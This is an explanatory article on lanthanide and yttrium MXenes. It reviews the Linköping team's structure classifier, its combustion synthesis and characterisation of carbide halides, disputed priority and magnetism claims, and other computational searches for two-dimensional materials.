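It combined seven lanthanides (praseodymium, neodymium, samarium, gadolinium, terbium, holmium and thulium) with fluorine and bromine, which gave 14 compounds. Three yttrium compounds brought the total to 17.

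| Status before the experiments | Compounds | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Already known as a MXene | Y2CF2 | 1 |
| Among the 38 overlooked compounds | Y2CBr2, Y2CCl2, Gd2CF2, Gd2CBr2, Ho2CF2 | 5 |
| Reported as new, with fluorine | Pr2CF2, Nd2CF2, Sm2CF2, Tb2CF2, Tm2CF2 | 5 |
| Reported as new, with bromine | Pr2CBr2, Nd2CBr2, Sm2CBr2, Tb2CBr2, Ho2CBr2, Tm2CBr2 | 6 |

### Combustion synthesis

The team used self-propagating high-temperature synthesis, or combustion synthesis, in which a powder mixture, once lit, produces enough heat to complete its own reaction. For Y2CF2 they mixed yttrium with PTFE, the polymer sold as Teflon:

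4 Y + C2F4 → 2 Y2CF2

PTFE is a long chain of C2F4 units. It has two fluorine atoms for every carbon atom, the same ratio as Y2CF2, so in principle nothing is left over from the reaction.

An electrically heated tungsten coil lights the mixture in about 5 seconds. At 300 to 400 °C the PTFE near the coil breaks up into C2F4 molecules, and at about 660 °C these split into reactive fragments, each with one carbon atom and up to three fluorine atoms. The fragments react with the yttrium, and the heat from that reaction starts the same steps in the neighboring powder. The team measured a combustion temperature of 1,740 K (1,467 °C). The whole process, including cooling to room temperature, took about five minutes.

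Linköping University says the team made its MXenes "in just a few seconds". Ignition takes about that long, and the reaction may cross a small pellet nearly as fast, but the only time the preprint gives for the whole process is five minutes. The university also says the method needs no external heating, but the coil provides some. The team's wording, that it needs no *sustained* external heating, is more accurate. The method saves time and energy, but the mixture still gets as hot as the furnaces in which chemists make MAX phases.

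The pellet was 113 K hotter than the 1,627 K the team had calculated for a mixture that loses no heat. A real pellet does lose heat, so it should have stayed below that figure. A likely reason is a side reaction in which some of the yttrium combines with fluorine to form yttrium fluoride, YF3, and releases a lot of heat. This reaction also used up material, and in the first attempts only about 60% of the product was Y2CF2. Adding more carbon than the equation requires suppressed the fluoride and raised the share to about 90%.

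The bromides were harder to control. Here the team used carbon tetrabromide and extra carbon:

4 Y + CBr4 + C → 2 Y2CBr2

Carbon tetrabromide melts at 94 °C and decomposes at about 190 °C, but the mixture reached 2,362 K (2,089 °C). When the mixture was pressed into a pellet, it gave off bromine too quickly, and only about 45% of the product was Y2CBr2. Using loose powder in a graphite-lined crucible with a lid raised that share to more than 85%. Hexachloroethane, C2Cl6, supplied the chlorine for Y2CCl2.

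The team claims only to be the first to make MXenes by combustion synthesis, though the university calls this "a completely new way" of making them. Members of the team had already used combustion synthesis to make a MAX phase, and other chemists had made MXenes without a MAX phase. Druffel, Lanetti and colleagues (2019), in *Synthesis and Electronic Structure of a Crystalline Stack of MXene Sheets*, made Y2CF2 itself by a high-temperature reaction between solids.

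The ingredients also have a close precedent. In December 2025, Talapin's group in Chicago reported growing MXenes with tetrachloroethylene (C2Cl4), which has the same structure as the building block of PTFE but with chlorine in place of fluorine. According to the University of Chicago, the product was 90% MXene by weight, compared with at most 60% in the group's 2023 work. The Linköping team's advance was to have such a reaction generate its own heat.

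Speed alone does not set combustion synthesis apart either. In Rice University's *Rice lab develops new technique for rapid production of advanced materials*, chemist James Tour's group describes turning a MAX phase into a MXene in under 30 seconds with flash heating and a mixture of gases. That time excludes making the MAX phase, so combustion synthesis is probably still quicker from start to finish.

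Avoiding hydrofluoric acid improves safety. But bromine is also toxic, and a factory would have to contain a reaction that passes 2,000 °C within moments. It is hard to judge how difficult that would be from the small quantities in a laboratory crucible.

### Identifying the product

A coloured powder from a crucible could be almost anything, so the team compared each product with the structure it expected. The main method was X-ray diffraction. Evenly spaced planes of atoms reflect X-rays strongly only at certain angles, which follow Bragg's law:

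λ = 2*d* sin θ

Here λ is the wavelength of the X-rays, *d* is the distance between planes, and θ is the angle between the beam and the planes. In Y2CF2 the sheets repeat every 6.29 ångströms. With X-rays from a copper source (wavelength 1.54 ångströms), the first reflection should deflect the beam by 2θ = 14.1°. In Y2CBr2 the sheets repeat every 9.75 ångströms, so the angle falls to 9.1°. A chemist can therefore distinguish the two compounds by a single peak.

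Identifying all the compounds in a mixture takes more work. In Rietveld refinement, a program calculates the full diffraction pattern of each compound that might be present, adds the patterns together, and adjusts each compound's unit-cell dimensions and amount until the total matches the measurement. This gives the unit-cell sizes and the sample's purity, though the purity covers only crystalline material because glassy or very disordered material produces no sharp peaks.

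X-rays are also poor at detecting carbon beside heavy metals. They scatter from electrons, and carbon has only six, compared with 39 for yttrium and 69 for thulium. Other light atoms can also occupy the space between two metal planes. The 1987 article on Lu2CCl2, for example, also describes a lutetium chloride with hydrogen in place of carbon. So a good match to the diffraction pattern is strong evidence for the metal and halogen planes but weaker evidence for the carbon.

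The team also used a scanning transmission electron microscope, which passes a narrow beam through a very thin piece of crystal and can show columns of atoms. From the side, Y2CBr2 appeared as pairs of yttrium planes with bromine on both faces and a gap before the next sheet. Heavier atoms look brighter in these images, so bromine stands out more clearly than fluorine. X-rays emitted under an electron beam showed about one halogen atom for every metal atom, matching the formula M2CT2.

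Raman spectroscopy gave better evidence for the carbon. A laser makes the atoms in a crystal vibrate, and the scattered light reveals the frequencies. For Y2CF2 the team calculated four lines, at about 138, 245, 320 and 367 inverse centimetres (cm⁻¹), and the measured spectrum contained all four. The line produced by yttrium and carbon atoms moving within the plane of the sheet was close to its calculated frequency. A crystal with hydrogen or nothing in the core would not have matched.

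The strongest line, from yttrium and fluorine atoms moving towards and away from each other, was at 254 cm⁻¹ instead of the calculated 245. The team attributes the difference to the spacing of the sheets, which is 6.29 ångströms in the real crystal and 6.35 in the calculated one. A more compressed crystal has stiffer bonds, which vibrate faster. The thulium compound supports this explanation, because its measured and calculated spacings agree to within 0.03 ångströms and the team saw no shift.

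Last, the team checked the band gap, the smallest energy an electron must gain before it can carry current through a semiconductor. They estimated it from the light the powder absorbed. For Y2CF2 the result was 2.09 electronvolts (eV), compared with a calculated value of 1.96 eV and an earlier measurement of 1.9 eV. For Tm2CF2 the measured gap was 2.07 eV and the calculated gap was 2.02 eV.

Most MXenes conduct like metals, and counting electrons explains why these compounds do not. The two yttrium atoms readily give up three electrons each. The carbon atom takes four of these six and the two fluorine atoms take one each, leaving none to carry current. Each titanium atom can give up four, so Ti2CCl2 has two electrons left over. Calculations by Fang and colleagues support this explanation for the lanthanide chlorides.

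A matching band gap is nevertheless weak evidence of a compound's identity. Fang and colleagues reported in 2024 that Gd2CCl2 had a measured gap of 0.39 eV and a calculated gap of 0.38 eV, and that their whole series ranged from 0.32 to 1.22 eV. When *Nature* published the work in 2026, the range was 1.26 to 1.71 eV, according to the Chinese Academy of Sciences' *Sublayer Chemistry Enables Semiconducting and Magnetic Lanthanide MXenes* (2026). The two ranges do not overlap, so unless the group dropped all the compounds with narrow gaps, it must have revised some of its measurements, including ones that had seemed to match theory. The evidence for the Linköping compounds is stronger because diffraction, microscopy and Raman spectra all point to the same structure.

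### Purity and exposure to air

The team reached purities of about 90% for Y2CF2 and over 85% for Y2CBr2 after adjusting the recipes. The new compounds can be much less pure. Only about 54% of the Tm2CF2 sample was Tm2CF2, and the rest included a thulium carbide, Tm2C3, and thulium fluoride, TmF3. Extra carbon had solved the fluoride problem for yttrium, but this sample already contained an unwanted carbide, so adding carbon might replace the fluoride with more carbide.

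An impure sample can still prove that a compound exists, because an electron microscope can examine a single grain and diffraction can distinguish several crystalline compounds in a mixture. Low purity is a bigger problem for measuring properties, because everything in the powder affects its light absorption and magnetism.

Air also changes the compounds. The team kept its samples under argon and exposed Tm2CF2 to air for only about 10 seconds while moving it into a microscope. The sample examined there contained little oxygen. When left in air, the green powder slowly turned light red and seemed to swell, which the team attributes to a reaction with oxygen or water. X-ray diffraction still detected the MXene after a month, but this does not show how much had survived. Fang and colleagues also found their chlorides and bromides sensitive to moisture and handled the ingredients under argon.

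This limits what the materials could be used for, at least without a protective coating. They are unlikely to suit water purification, which Linköping University mentions as a possible application of MXenes in general, because the powder reacts with damp air.

### How far the experiments test the classifier

The classifier checked only whether the atom positions in a file form M2XT2 sheets, so researchers have to make a compound to test whether real atoms take up those positions.

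Six of the 17 compounds appear with scores on the team's list of 50: Y2CF2 and the five overlooked ones. They scored between 0.848 and 0.974, and all six proved to be layered. Chemists had already described all six, so this result mainly confirms the old reports. The sample is also small. Even if the team had drawn the six at random from the 270 hits, all six would be correct about one time in 20 with only 61% of the hits right.

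The 17 were far from a random sample, since all of them came from the family that most resembles known MXenes. The experiments therefore don't resolve the main doubt about the classifier, which is whether its high scores for the oxysulfides are justified.

The 11 new compounds are better evidence that the list is useful. The team used the old carbide halides as a guide and made their chemical relatives. To test whether the scores themselves help predict what a chemist can make, the team would also have had to attempt some low-scoring compounds and report how often the high-scoring and low-scoring ones failed. The main text of the preprint describes no failed attempts.

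### Forty-five calculated compounds

The team also used density functional theory to study 45 compounds, each combining one of 15 metals with fluorine, chlorine or bromine. Yttrium and all the lanthanides would make 16 metals, so one is missing, presumably promethium, which is radioactive and very scarce.

A compound had to pass three tests to count as stable. The first compares its energy with that of the lowest-energy mixture of other compounds. The lowest possible energies form a boundary called the convex hull, and a compound above it could in principle release energy by breaking down. The team accepted compounds up to 0.2 eV per atom above the hull. The second test checks that the atoms return to their places after a small displacement, and the third checks that the crystal resists being stretched or sheared.

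Forty-three of the 45 passed. The failures were La2CCl2 and La2CBr2, whose atoms would move spontaneously into some other arrangement.

The energy limit is generous, since it allows a full electronvolt for each five-atom formula unit. The experiments give some support for not setting it much lower. Four of the bromides the team made lie clearly above the hull:

| Compound | Energy above the hull (eV per atom) |
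|---|---|
| Pr2CBr2 | 0.12 |
| Tb2CBr2 | 0.09 |
| Gd2CBr2 | 0.08 |
| Ho2CBr2 | 0.07 |

A limit of 0.05 would have been too strict, because it would have wrongly ruled out all four. But these successes do not show that every compound below 0.2 can exist.

The team made 17 of the 43 compounds and offers the other 26 as targets for future work. Chemists have already made several of these. Lu2CCl2 and Gd2CCl2 are on the team's own list of overlooked compounds, and Fang and colleagues report chlorides of gadolinium, terbium, dysprosium, holmium, erbium and lutetium, along with Er2CBr2. Fang's general formula also covers the bromides of dysprosium and lutetium. That accounts for seven to nine of the 26, so only 17 to 19 would be new.

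Among the rest, the three europium carbides look doubtful. *Pivotal Role of Surface Terminations* found stable or nearly stable europium MXenes only among nitrides, whereas the Linköping team predicts that all three carbides are stable. The two sets of calculations may have used different energy limits. Europium's chemistry is another reason for caution. It often gives up two electrons instead of three, and two such atoms would supply only four of the six electrons that the carbon and halogen atoms need. The team's calculations put europium somewhere between the two states.

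### Predicted and measured magnetism

Lanthanide atoms often have unpaired electrons, which make them behave like tiny magnets. In a ferromagnet these line up in the same direction, whereas in an antiferromagnet neighbours cancel out. The team compared the calculated energies of several arrangements for each compound and found that the result depended mainly on the metal:

| Predicted state | Metals |
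|---|---|
| Non-magnetic | Y, La, Lu |
| Ferromagnetic | Ce, Nd, Er, Yb |
| Antiferromagnetic | Pr, Sm, Eu, Gd, Tb, Dy, Ho, Tm |

The team's experimental evidence comes from a 1992 article by Cockcroft and colleagues, who found that Ho2CF2 becomes antiferromagnetic below 3.7 K. This agrees with the prediction for holmium, but it covers only one compound, and the magnetic ordering occurs only near absolute zero. Linköping University's statement that rare earths can make MXenes magnetic is reasonable, but for the 11 new compounds it is based on calculation.

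Fang and colleagues did measure magnetism, and their results mostly conflict with these predictions. They reported ferromagnetism in chlorides and bromides of gadolinium, terbium, dysprosium, holmium and erbium, with ordering temperatures between 36 and 60 K. The Linköping calculations also predict ferromagnetism for the erbium compounds, but antiferromagnetism for those of the other four metals. The two groups' calculations conflict as well, because Fang and colleagues calculated that Gd2CCl2 is ferromagnetic.

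Measurements on holmium compounds suggest that the halogen affects the magnetic order, contrary to the Linköping team's prediction. Cockcroft and colleagues found that Ho2CF2 is antiferromagnetic, while Fang and colleagues found that the holmium chloride and bromide are ferromagnetic. The wider gaps between sheets in the chloride and bromide may change how neighbouring sheets influence each other, or a magnetic impurity may have produced the ferromagnetic signal in the Ningbo samples. Neutron diffraction would be a good way to decide, because it can reveal the direction of the atomic magnets.

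### Who first made lanthanide MXenes

The Linköping team says its experiments add all seven lanthanides it tested to the MXene family. Fang and colleagues had posted their work on six lanthanides in October 2024, and *Nature* had published it before the Linköping preprint came out.

The table shows which halogens each group combined with each metal. The second column covers only compounds on the Linköping list.

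| Metal | Made before 2011 | Ningbo group | Linköping team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Praseodymium | – | – | F, Br |
| Neodymium | – | – | F, Br |
| Samarium | – | – | F, Br |
| Gadolinium | Br (1985), F (1991), Cl (1994) | Cl, Br | F, Br |
| Terbium | – | Cl, Br | F, Br |
| Dysprosium | – | Cl, Br | – |
| Holmium | F (1992) | Cl, Br | F, Br |
| Erbium | – | Cl, Br | – |
| Thulium | – | – | F, Br |
| Lutetium | Cl (1987) | Cl, Br | – |

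The Ningbo group was therefore the first to make gadolinium, terbium and holmium compounds under the name MXene. Linköping can still claim four of its seven new metals: praseodymium, neodymium, samarium and thulium. It can also claim nine of its 11 new compounds, since the Ningbo work covers Tb2CBr2 and Ho2CBr2. The fluorides Tb2CF2 and Tm2CF2 still count as new because the Ningbo group made no fluorides.

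Saffar Shamshirgar and colleagues cite the Ningbo preprint only for Er2CCl2 and describe it as structural data in a repository. This gives too little credit to work that included synthesizing a series of compounds and measuring their band gaps and magnetism.

The Ningbo group's claim to be first also depends on what counts as a MXene. Xia and Huang report that the group made lanthanide MXenes for the first time, and the Chinese Academy of Sciences counts six previously unreported ones. The general formula in the 2024 preprint covers six metals and two halogens, or 12 compounds, so "six" may refer to the metals. If MXenes are defined by their structure, U. Schwanitz-Schüller and Arndt Simon preceded both groups when they described Gd2CBr2 in 1985.

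By the same standard, Linköping's count of seven new metals is questionable. The team's list of overlooked compounds includes an oxysulfide of each of the seven. If those oxysulfides are MXenes, chemists had made MXenes containing all seven metals long before the 2026 experiments. The metals count as new in 2026 only under a narrower definition that excludes the oxysulfides.

Praseodymium, neodymium and samarium are the most interesting additions because Fang and colleagues had concluded that the lighter lanthanides, from lanthanum to europium, do not readily form MXenes. These metals have larger atoms, and their halides tended to react with carbon to form crystals bonded in all three dimensions, such as La3CBr3. But the Linköping team's microscope images of Pr2CBr2 show separate layers with bromine on their surfaces.

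The heating may explain the difference. The Ningbo group kept its mixtures in a furnace for 12 hours, long enough for atoms to settle into the most stable arrangement. A combustion reaction cools within minutes and could trap a less stable one. Of the four bromides whose energies the team gives in its main text, Pr2CBr2 is also the farthest above the convex hull. Heating a sample of Pr2CBr2 for several hours in a sealed tube would test this explanation, because the layers should disappear if it is right.

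## Other ways to search for two-dimensional materials by computer

The Linköping classifier measures only how closely a crystal resembles known examples. Other groups have designed searches to assess whether a crystal's sheets would separate, or whether chemists could make a compound that nobody has made. The laboratory work did not test the oxysulfides, and for them a calculation of bond strength would be more useful than a better classifier.

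### Learning from successes alone

Databases record the compounds chemists have made, but rarely the ones they tried and failed to make. An unreported compound may be impossible to make, or nobody may have tried. An ordinary classifier is hard to train on these data because it needs examples of both compounds that can be made and compounds that can't. Positive and unlabelled (PU) learning treats every unreported compound as unknown rather than as a failure.

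*Prediction of Synthesis of 2D Metal Carbides and Nitrides (MXenes)*, by Frey, Wang and colleagues (2019), applied PU learning to 66 MXenes without terminations. Each combined one of 11 metals with carbon or nitrogen in one of three thicknesses. Chemists had already made ten of the 66. The program picked ten of the other 56 at random, temporarily labelled them as failures, and trained a decision tree to tell them from the ten successes. The tree then scored the remaining 46. The program repeated this with a new random ten, for 1,000 rounds in all, and averaged each compound's scores from the trees that had not trained on it. Most of the trees' inputs were calculated quantities, such as the M–X bond length, the formation energy and the charge on each atom.

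Eighteen compounds scored above 0.5, the group's threshold for a promising target. To test the method, the group hid one known MXene at a time, and the program recognised it more than 75% of the time. They had no set of confirmed failures, so they could not measure how often compounds that cannot be made score above 0.5. Their one informal check was Cr2C, which they had failed to make with either hydrofluoric acid or molten salt and which scored only 0.25.

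The Linköping list contains terminated versions of six of the 56 undecided compounds, so it can serve as a further test. Four of them (Ti2N, Zr2C, Ta2C and Sc2C) were among the 18, while Sc2N and Zr2N were not. Choosing 18 of the 56 at random would have included about two of the six. The result is encouraging, although six compounds make a small test.

Only Ti2N was a forecast in the usual sense. Saffar Shamshirgar and colleagues date Ti2NCl2 to 2020, although the article they cite for it is from 2023. Chemists had described Ta2CS2 in 1970, and Zr2CCl2 and Sc2CCl2 in 1986. Three cores were therefore listed as undecided in the 2019 data even though chemists had already made them with terminations. An ordinary classifier would have been trained to treat these three as failures.

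Researchers have since applied PU learning to crystals in general. *Synthesizability Prediction of Crystalline Structures with Structure-Aware Feature Learning and Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) cites versions that use a compound's composition, its full structure, or synthesis records that people collected from the literature.

### Which solids an acid could turn into sheets

Members of the Linköping group had already run a very different search, described in *Two-dimensional materials by large-scale computations and chemical exfoliation of layered solids* (Bjoerk, Zhou and colleagues, 2024). They looked for solids that would turn into sheets if an acid dissolved one of their elements, as hydrofluoric acid does to a MAX phase. For each kind of atom, they calculated the energy needed to move it from the crystal into an acidic solution. A negative value means removing the atom releases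 energy, so the acid should be able to etch it away.

The group narrowed 66,643 materials to 119 candidates, according to Linköping University (2024). They then made one of these, YRu2Si2, and removed its yttrium with hydrofluoric acid. In electron microscope images, the layered product looked like the pages of a book. Its formula is Ru2SixOy, where x and y are unspecified amounts of silicon and oxygen. The university said the method "enables the synthesis of hundreds of new 2D materials", but this overstates the results, because the search found only 119 candidates and the group had succeeded with one.

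This search was very unlikely to find the forgotten MXenes. The 2026 search could not have found YRu2Si2, because its filter excludes ruthenium and silicon.

A negative removal energy predicts that an element will leave a compound, but it does not guarantee that the rest will keep its shape. In *Discovery of self-assembled Ru/Si heterostructures with unique periodic nanostripe patterns* (2024), chemists etched the lanthanum out of a related compound of lanthanum, ruthenium and silicon. All of the lanthanum left, but the ruthenium and silicon rearranged and did not form single sheets.

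The 2024 result has mostly led to more calculations. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Surface oxygen termination-dependent topological states in two-dimensional Ru2Si2Ox (x = 1, 2)*, predicted that the amount of oxygen on the ruthenium silicide sheets would change their electronic state. They modelled ordered sheets with one or two oxygen atoms per formula unit, and the material in the laboratory may be different.

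Berger, Bagheri and Komsa (2025), in *Screening of material defects using universal machine-learning interatomic potentials*, made the etching test much faster by replacing density functional theory with a machine-learned potential, a model trained on many earlier calculations to estimate the energy of any arrangement of atoms. They checked it against the Linköping group's results for 77 layered solids. The model's typical error was large, at 0.67 electronvolts, but the test depends mainly on whether the energy is negative, and the model separated etchable from non-etchable atoms in nearly every case. The few mistakes involved ruthenium, which is also in the only material the 2024 search confirmed.

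Berger and his co-authors then calculated the energy of removing an atom from each of 86,259 Materials Project entries and used simulated etching to propose new two-dimensional materials. They ignored any value within 0.75 electronvolts of zero because the model's errors could easily change its sign.

### Finding layers by the stiffness of bonds

Most searches for separable sheets start with geometry. In *Two-dimensional materials from high-throughput computational exfoliation of experimentally known compounds*, Mounet and colleagues screened 108,423 known compounds and found 5,619 that looked layered from the distances between their atoms. They then used quantum-mechanical calculations to identify 1,825 whose layers should separate easily or with some effort.

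A geometric test can miss layers joined by short but weak bonds, because distance is an imperfect guide to bond strength. *Massive Discovery of Low-Dimensional Materials from Universal Computational Strategy* (Bagheri, Berger and colleagues, 2026) used force constants to look for these layers. A force constant is like the stiffness of a spring joining two atoms. The team came from the University of Jyväskylä and the University of Oulu in Finland and Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden.

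Their program links two atoms only if the force constant between them reaches a threshold. The threshold starts at the highest value that leaves every atom with at least one link. The program then counts the directions in which each linked group repeats. A sheet repeats in two directions and an ordinary solid in all three. The program then raises the threshold step by step to give the result a score between 0 and 1.

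Calculating force constants for tens of thousands of crystals with density functional theory would have taken too long, so the team used a machine-learned potential called MatterSim. In a test on 4,458 materials, MatterSim gave the same dimensionality as density functional theory for 90.2% of them.

The team started from 153,234 Materials Project entries and removed those that a geometric test had already identified as sheets, chains or clusters. They also removed very unstable compounds, crystals with large unit cells, and compounds containing elements the model handled badly, including lanthanum, ytterbium and lutetium. That left 35,689 entries, of which 24,515 proved stable against small displacements of their atoms. Using the force constants, the team found low-dimensional parts in 9,139 of these, including 3,057 made up of sheets.

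The team calculated the energy holding these sheets together. For 183 materials it was 35 thousandths of an electronvolt (meV) per square ångström or less, which the team counted as easy to separate, and for another 953 it was below 125. The other 1,921, or 63%, were above that limit, so their sheets could not realistically be pulled apart, even though they are clearly defined. Of the 1,136 materials below the limit, 887 were missing from the databases of two-dimensional materials that the team checked, and the team did not make any of them.

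### Finding the weakest place to cut

Physicists in Dresden also searched for sheets in crystals that do not look layered, but they estimated the energy of each bond instead of its stiffness. Barnowsky, Timm and Friedrich (2025), in *High-Throughput Prediction of Exfoliable Non-van der Waals Materials from a Universal Potential*, used a formula that needs only the two elements and the distance *r* between them:

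V(r) = D(1 − e^(α(r₀ − r)))² + Ce^(−γr)/r

The first part describes a bond with a preferred length r₀, where D sets the depth of the energy well and α sets its width. The second part describes the force between charged ions, which fades with distance at a rate set by γ. The group used earlier quantum-mechanical calculations to fit the five constants (D, α, r₀, C and γ) separately for 1,540 pairs of elements.

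The program looks for sheets in two ways. It can delete the weakest bonds one after another until only sheets remain, which allows for uneven surfaces. Or it can try flat cuts through the crystal and choose the one that breaks the least bond energy per unit of area. In both cases it calculates a ratio:

R = energy to break up the sheet / energy to free the sheet from the crystal

A high ratio means that the sheet should come away before it falls apart.

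The group applied this to 24,566 crystals from AFLOW's collection of ICSD structures, after excluding those that Mounet's test had classed as layered. The program found 44,030 possible surfaces or sheets. In 17,897 cases the sheet had the same composition as the crystal, and 2,531 distinct sheets also had a ratio above 1.5. Density functional theory calculations then showed that about 86% of these would take less energy to free than hematene, a sheet of iron oxide that chemists have already separated from the mineral hematite. idw's *From crystal to new 2D materials space* (2026) announced the work's publication in *Nature Communications* in October.

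In a test on 29 materials that other researchers had split into sheets, the method found the right plane for 23. Only six of the 29 had a ratio above the cutoff of 1.5, so the shortlist would have missed most of the known successes, including hematene, with a ratio of 1.06. The group chose a high cutoff because small errors in bond energy matter most when the ratio is close to 1. As with the 2019 work on MXenes, the test included no confirmed failures, so the rate of false hits is unknown. The group made no new sheets.

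### Calculating whether a MXene is stable

Biby and Musgrave (2026), in *High-Fidelity In Silico Dataset of Ordered Binary and Ternary MXenes*, built 1,040 single MXene sheets on a computer rather than searching for existing crystals. They put 13 metals and either carbon or nitrogen into known patterns, then used density functional theory to calculate how stable each sheet would be.

All 1,040 lie above the convex hull under ordinary conditions, so none is fully stable. Heating to between 500 and 2,000 K would stabilise 115 of them, and a pressure of 10 gigapascals would stabilise 23, including 20 that heating would also stabilise. Three more, containing manganese or iron, would be stable with a suitable supply of carbon, bringing the total to 121. Chemists had already reported nine of these, and Biby and Musgrave did not make any of the others.

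The sheets have no terminations, which greatly limits how well the dataset's results apply to real MXenes. The Linköping list of 50 includes terminated versions of ten M2X cores that are also in the dataset. Biby and Musgrave found stabilising conditions for only two of the ten, Sc2C and Y2C. They found none for Ti2C, Nb2C or Mo2C. Chemists have nevertheless made all three with chlorine on their surfaces, so terminations can evidently change whether a sheet is stable.

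The calculations also support only six of the 18 MXenes that Frey and colleagues had picked. They show no route to the two tungsten carbides among them, W3C2 and W4C3. But they also show no route to Zr2C, Ta2C or Ti2N, which all exist with terminations, so the disagreement is weak evidence against the 2019 predictions.

### One bromide and one oxysulfide

Y2CBr2 and Gd2O2S show how much the choice of test matters. The Linköping classifier gave them almost the same score. The force-based and bond-based results below are inferred from the two crystal structures, not taken from published results for these compounds.

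Y2CBr2 is the simpler case. Its cell has nearly the same volume as Ho2CBr2's, so its bromine atoms should also be about 2.9 ångströms from the metal in their own sheet and about 5.2 from the metal across the gap. A geometric test would class it as layered, so both the Finnish-Swedish team and the Dresden group would have removed it before starting their searches.

If someone applied the force test anyway, it should find the sheets easily. At its starting threshold, the test keeps each atom's stiffest link and any others that are identical by symmetry. Each carbon atom would keep its six bonds to yttrium, and each bromine atom would keep its three. These bonds connect all five planes. The test would discard the contacts between bromine atoms on opposite sides of the gap, which are far weaker. The bond-energy test should also separate the crystal at this gap.

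In Gd2O2S, the oxygen bonds across the supposed gap are almost as short as those within a sheet. The bonds to sulfur are much longer. The two gadolinium planes on either side of the sulfur are about 3.8 ångströms apart, and each gadolinium atom is 2.224 ångströms to the side, so the distance is

√(1.9² + 2.224²) ≈ 2.9 Å

They are probably weaker too. A bond's strength can be roughly estimated by dividing an ion's charge equally among its bonds. Sulfur has a charge of 2 and six bonds, so each has a strength of 1/3, while oxygen has the same charge but only four bonds, so each has a strength of 1/2.

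The force test would then start with a threshold set by the sulfur bonds. The stronger oxygen bonds would all pass, including those across the gap, so the crystal would count as three-dimensional. At a slightly higher threshold, the sulfur atoms would no longer count as bonded, leaving layers of gadolinium and oxygen. Bagheri and colleagues found a similar arrangement in Eu2O2CN2, where small groups of carbon and nitrogen sit between layers of europium and oxygen.

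Deleting bonds in order of energy should also remove the sulfur first. The resulting Gd2O2 layers have a different composition from the crystal, so they could not have been on the Dresden shortlist. The result of a flat cut is harder to predict, because cutting beside the sulfur breaks three bonds of strength 1/3 in each unit cell, and cutting through the supposed gap breaks two of strength 1/2. Both add up to 1, so this rule does not favor either cut.

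| Test | Y2CBr2 | Gd2O2S |
|---|---|---|
| Linköping classifier | 0.974 | 0.972 |
| Distances between atoms | Layered | Three-dimensional |
| Force constants | Y2CBr2 sheets | Three-dimensional, then Gd2O2 layers and loose sulfur |
| Deleting the weakest bonds | Y2CBr2 sheets | Gd2O2 layers and loose sulfur |
| Cheapest flat cut | Between bromine planes | Uncertain |

Bi2O2Se, the closest known case, suggests that an oxysulfide might still split. It has layers of bismuth and oxygen with selenium between them, and researchers have cleaved it mechanically. The Dresden method identified the correct plane, with a ratio of 1.45 for a flat cut and 3.42 for deleting bonds. But a break at the sulfur in Gd2O2S would not give M2XT2 sheets. The Dresden group offers its program as a free web tool, so anyone with the structure file could replace this rough estimate with a proper one.

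### Choosing a method

A classifier or a simple geometric rule is the right choice for recognising a known arrangement of atoms. Neither the force-constant search nor the Dresden search would have returned Y2CBr2, because both targeted layers that others had missed. Searching by name would have been no better, since Biby and Musgrave count only four multilayer MXenes in the Materials Project, all without terminations. The Linköping team found dozens of terminated ones in that database and the OQMD by searching by structure.

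Predicting whether sheets will separate requires calculating an energy. For crystals with an obvious gap between the sheets, researchers can directly calculate the energy that holds the sheets together. Force constants and bond energies are more useful for crystals like the oxysulfides, where it is unclear what the sheets are. Because there are only 38 overlooked compounds, even slow quantum-mechanical calculations would be practical for all of them. The 2024 etching test suits solids that would form sheets only after losing an element.

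Chemists have already made the 38 overlooked compounds, so predicting whether a compound can be made matters for those that the Linköping team has only calculated. Stability calculations are a good first check if they include the terminations, but they cannot show which recipe will work. PU learning can use the record of what chemists have made, which has grown since Frey and colleagues had ten examples to learn from. It would help even more if chemists also published their failed attempts.
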